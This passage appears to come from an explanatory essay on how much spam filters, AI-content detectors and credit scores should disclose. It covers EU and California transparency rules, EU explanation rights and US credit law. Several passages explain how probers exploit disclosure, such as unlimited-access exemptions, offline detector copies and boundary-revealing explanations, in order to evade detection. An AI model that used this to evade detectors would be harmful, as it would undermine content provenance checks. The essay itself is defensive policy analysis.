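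Suppose a company that sends newsletters wants a lower spam score. An hour of rewording its emails lowers a word-based feature by 2, while an hour of removing people who never open the newsletter lowers a complaint-based feature by 1. If the filter gives both features the same weight, rewording lowers the score twice as much per hour. The company will remove those people only if the filter gives the complaint-based feature more than twice the weight of the word-based one.

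An operator can disclose the parts of a score that are hard to improve dishonestly. Google, for example, shows large senders how often Gmail users mark their mail as spam. A sender might still lower this rate by creating friendly accounts, so the operator has to keep checking that the measure is hard to fake.

Finding such a feature requires knowing what causes good behaviour, not only what predicts it. *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) shows that designing a rule that rewards real improvement involves a causal problem. Account age may predict good behaviour, for example, but a spammer can buy an old account and keep spamming. If a detector judges where a text or image came from, disclosing the score to someone who wants to pass only encourages them to disguise its origin.

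### The EU code on marking AI-generated content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to make the output detectable as AI-generated. This duty began in August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission.

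The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require a confidence score. The second draft, which the European Commission (2026) published in March, would have required signatories to give some indication of confidence in the result where technically feasible, but the final version omits this. Signatories must make the result easy to understand and say, where feasible, whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or another technique. They may also report how much of the content is AI-generated, and the code encourages them to consider separate levels of access for detailed results. An operator can therefore give the public a verdict and keep finer detail for experts.

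The detector generally has to be open to anyone who may see the content. But companies may restrict detectors of watermarks in ordinary text to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as researchers, journalists and regulators. The stated reason is that these detectors are less reliable and could mislead people. The restriction may last only until better methods are established.

The code encourages rate limits as a defence against malicious use, but signatories must give free access with no volume limit to several groups, including researchers, educational institutions, fact-checkers and civil society organisations. A prober who gets into one of these groups can send as many queries as they like, so the checks on membership matter more than the limit for everyone else. Companies may also release the detector as software instead of running it as an online service. A prober can then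 test inputs offline, where no rate limit applies.

The privacy rules make it harder to detect probing. Signatories must delete submitted content immediately after checking it, though they may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to prevent abuse. Systems like Blacklight need to store some information about earlier queries. A short fingerprint may be allowed because it isn't a verbatim copy of an image, but the code doesn't mention this use of fingerprints. An operator would need a valid legal basis and a short retention period.

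By February 2027, signatories must also make it easier to check content without trying every company's detector in turn. One option is a standard connection that passes queries between detectors. An operator that counts queries by sender could then mistake thousands of people using one shared service for a single client, or fail to spot a prober among them.

### California's verification tool

California's AI Transparency Act originally required large providers of generative AI to offer a free "AI detection tool". On 30 September 2026, eight weeks after the Act took effect, the state amended it to require a "disclosure verification tool" instead. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the amendment took effect immediately and removed the exemption for systems with fewer than a million monthly users.

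The new name describes the tool better. A company must embed hidden information in the images, video and audio its system creates, including the company's name, the system's name and version, and the time of creation. The tool lets people check whether the company's own system created or altered the content, and it reports any embedded information it finds. It doesn't have to handle text or estimate the probability that an unmarked image is AI-generated. A company can meet these requirements by reporting the embedded information without a confidence score.

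According to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.2*, the original law allowed reasonable limits on access in response to "demonstrable risks" to the system's security or integrity. The amended law lets a company set reasonable limits to prevent malicious use of the tool. That wording appears to allow query limits, although it doesn't give a number. The tool must also work without a visit to the company's website, so a limit on the web page alone would miss automated queries.

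The law makes it harder to identify people who use many accounts. Morrison Foerster notes that companies can't make access depend on personal information beyond what is strictly necessary for compliance. An operator would have to justify asking every user for a phone number or credit card. Slowing down all unusually heavy users requires less personal information, but it also slows down honest researchers.

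A simple answer can mislead the public as well. *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports the amendment author's argument that visible labels suggest unlabelled content is authentic. A tool that finds no information in an image creates the same risk, because the image may come from another company's system or someone may have removed the information. "No marking found" is more accurate than "not AI-generated" and gives a prober no more help.

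### Explaining automated decisions in Europe

The duties above concern detectors that companies offer to the public, while EU data protection law gives rights to people subject to automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice ruled on one such decision in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

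The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data to reach its result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be.

That kind of explanation can help a prober. If the toy detector's operator told the author of the comment (1, 3, 0) that lowering x1 by 0.653 would have been enough, the operator would reveal a point on the boundary that a prober would otherwise need about 12 verdicts to find. The operator could instead say that one fewer link would have been enough, which is still useful to the author but locates the boundary much less precisely.

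A company can't refuse an explanation simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. The authority or court can therefore see the exact formula without the customer automatically receiving it.

These rights are also poorly suited to probing. People can ask only about their own data, and the company can check their identity if it has reasonable doubts. It normally has a month to answer and can charge for excessive requests or refuse them. The rules can still apply to a vendor when its customer makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

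The right to this explanation applies to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which blocking one blog comment would rarely have. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that remove a user's content to tell the user why and whether they used automated tools. It doesn't require them to disclose a score, and it exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which includes much ordinary spam.

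### American credit scores

US law goes furthest towards disclosing an exact number. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, people can ask a credit bureau for their credit score and the range of possible scores. The bureau must also list the main factors that lowered the score, usually no more than four. Since 2011, a lender that turns someone down partly because of a credit score has had to send that person the score and these details without being asked.

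The law doesn't require the bureau to reveal the formula or the weight of each factor. A lender has a separate duty to explain a refusal, but under the official commentary on the rules for equal access to credit, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how long would have been enough. A bureau may charge a reasonable fee for a score that someone requests.

An exact credit score is less useful to a prober than an exact spam score because the inputs to a credit score take time and money to change. A person can't quickly test many versions of their payment history. Many ways of raising the score, such as paying bills on time, are also things lenders want people to do.

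People can still game a credit score. Some have paid strangers to add them as authorised users of a credit card with a long, clean record, which can raise their score without making them more likely to repay a loan. The developer of the FICO score, which many US lenders use, announced in 2007 that its next version would ignore authorised users. It then reversed the decision because the change would also have hurt people who genuinely share an account, such as married couples.

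The disclosure duty covers scores that lenders use to predict borrowers' behavior, such as whether they will default. A score that estimates whether a card payment is fraudulent generally falls outside that definition. Under the Act, a person's general right to see their credit file also doesn't extend to "any other risk scores or predictors". A company that checks payments for fraud therefore can't assume that credit score rules require it to show the payer its score.
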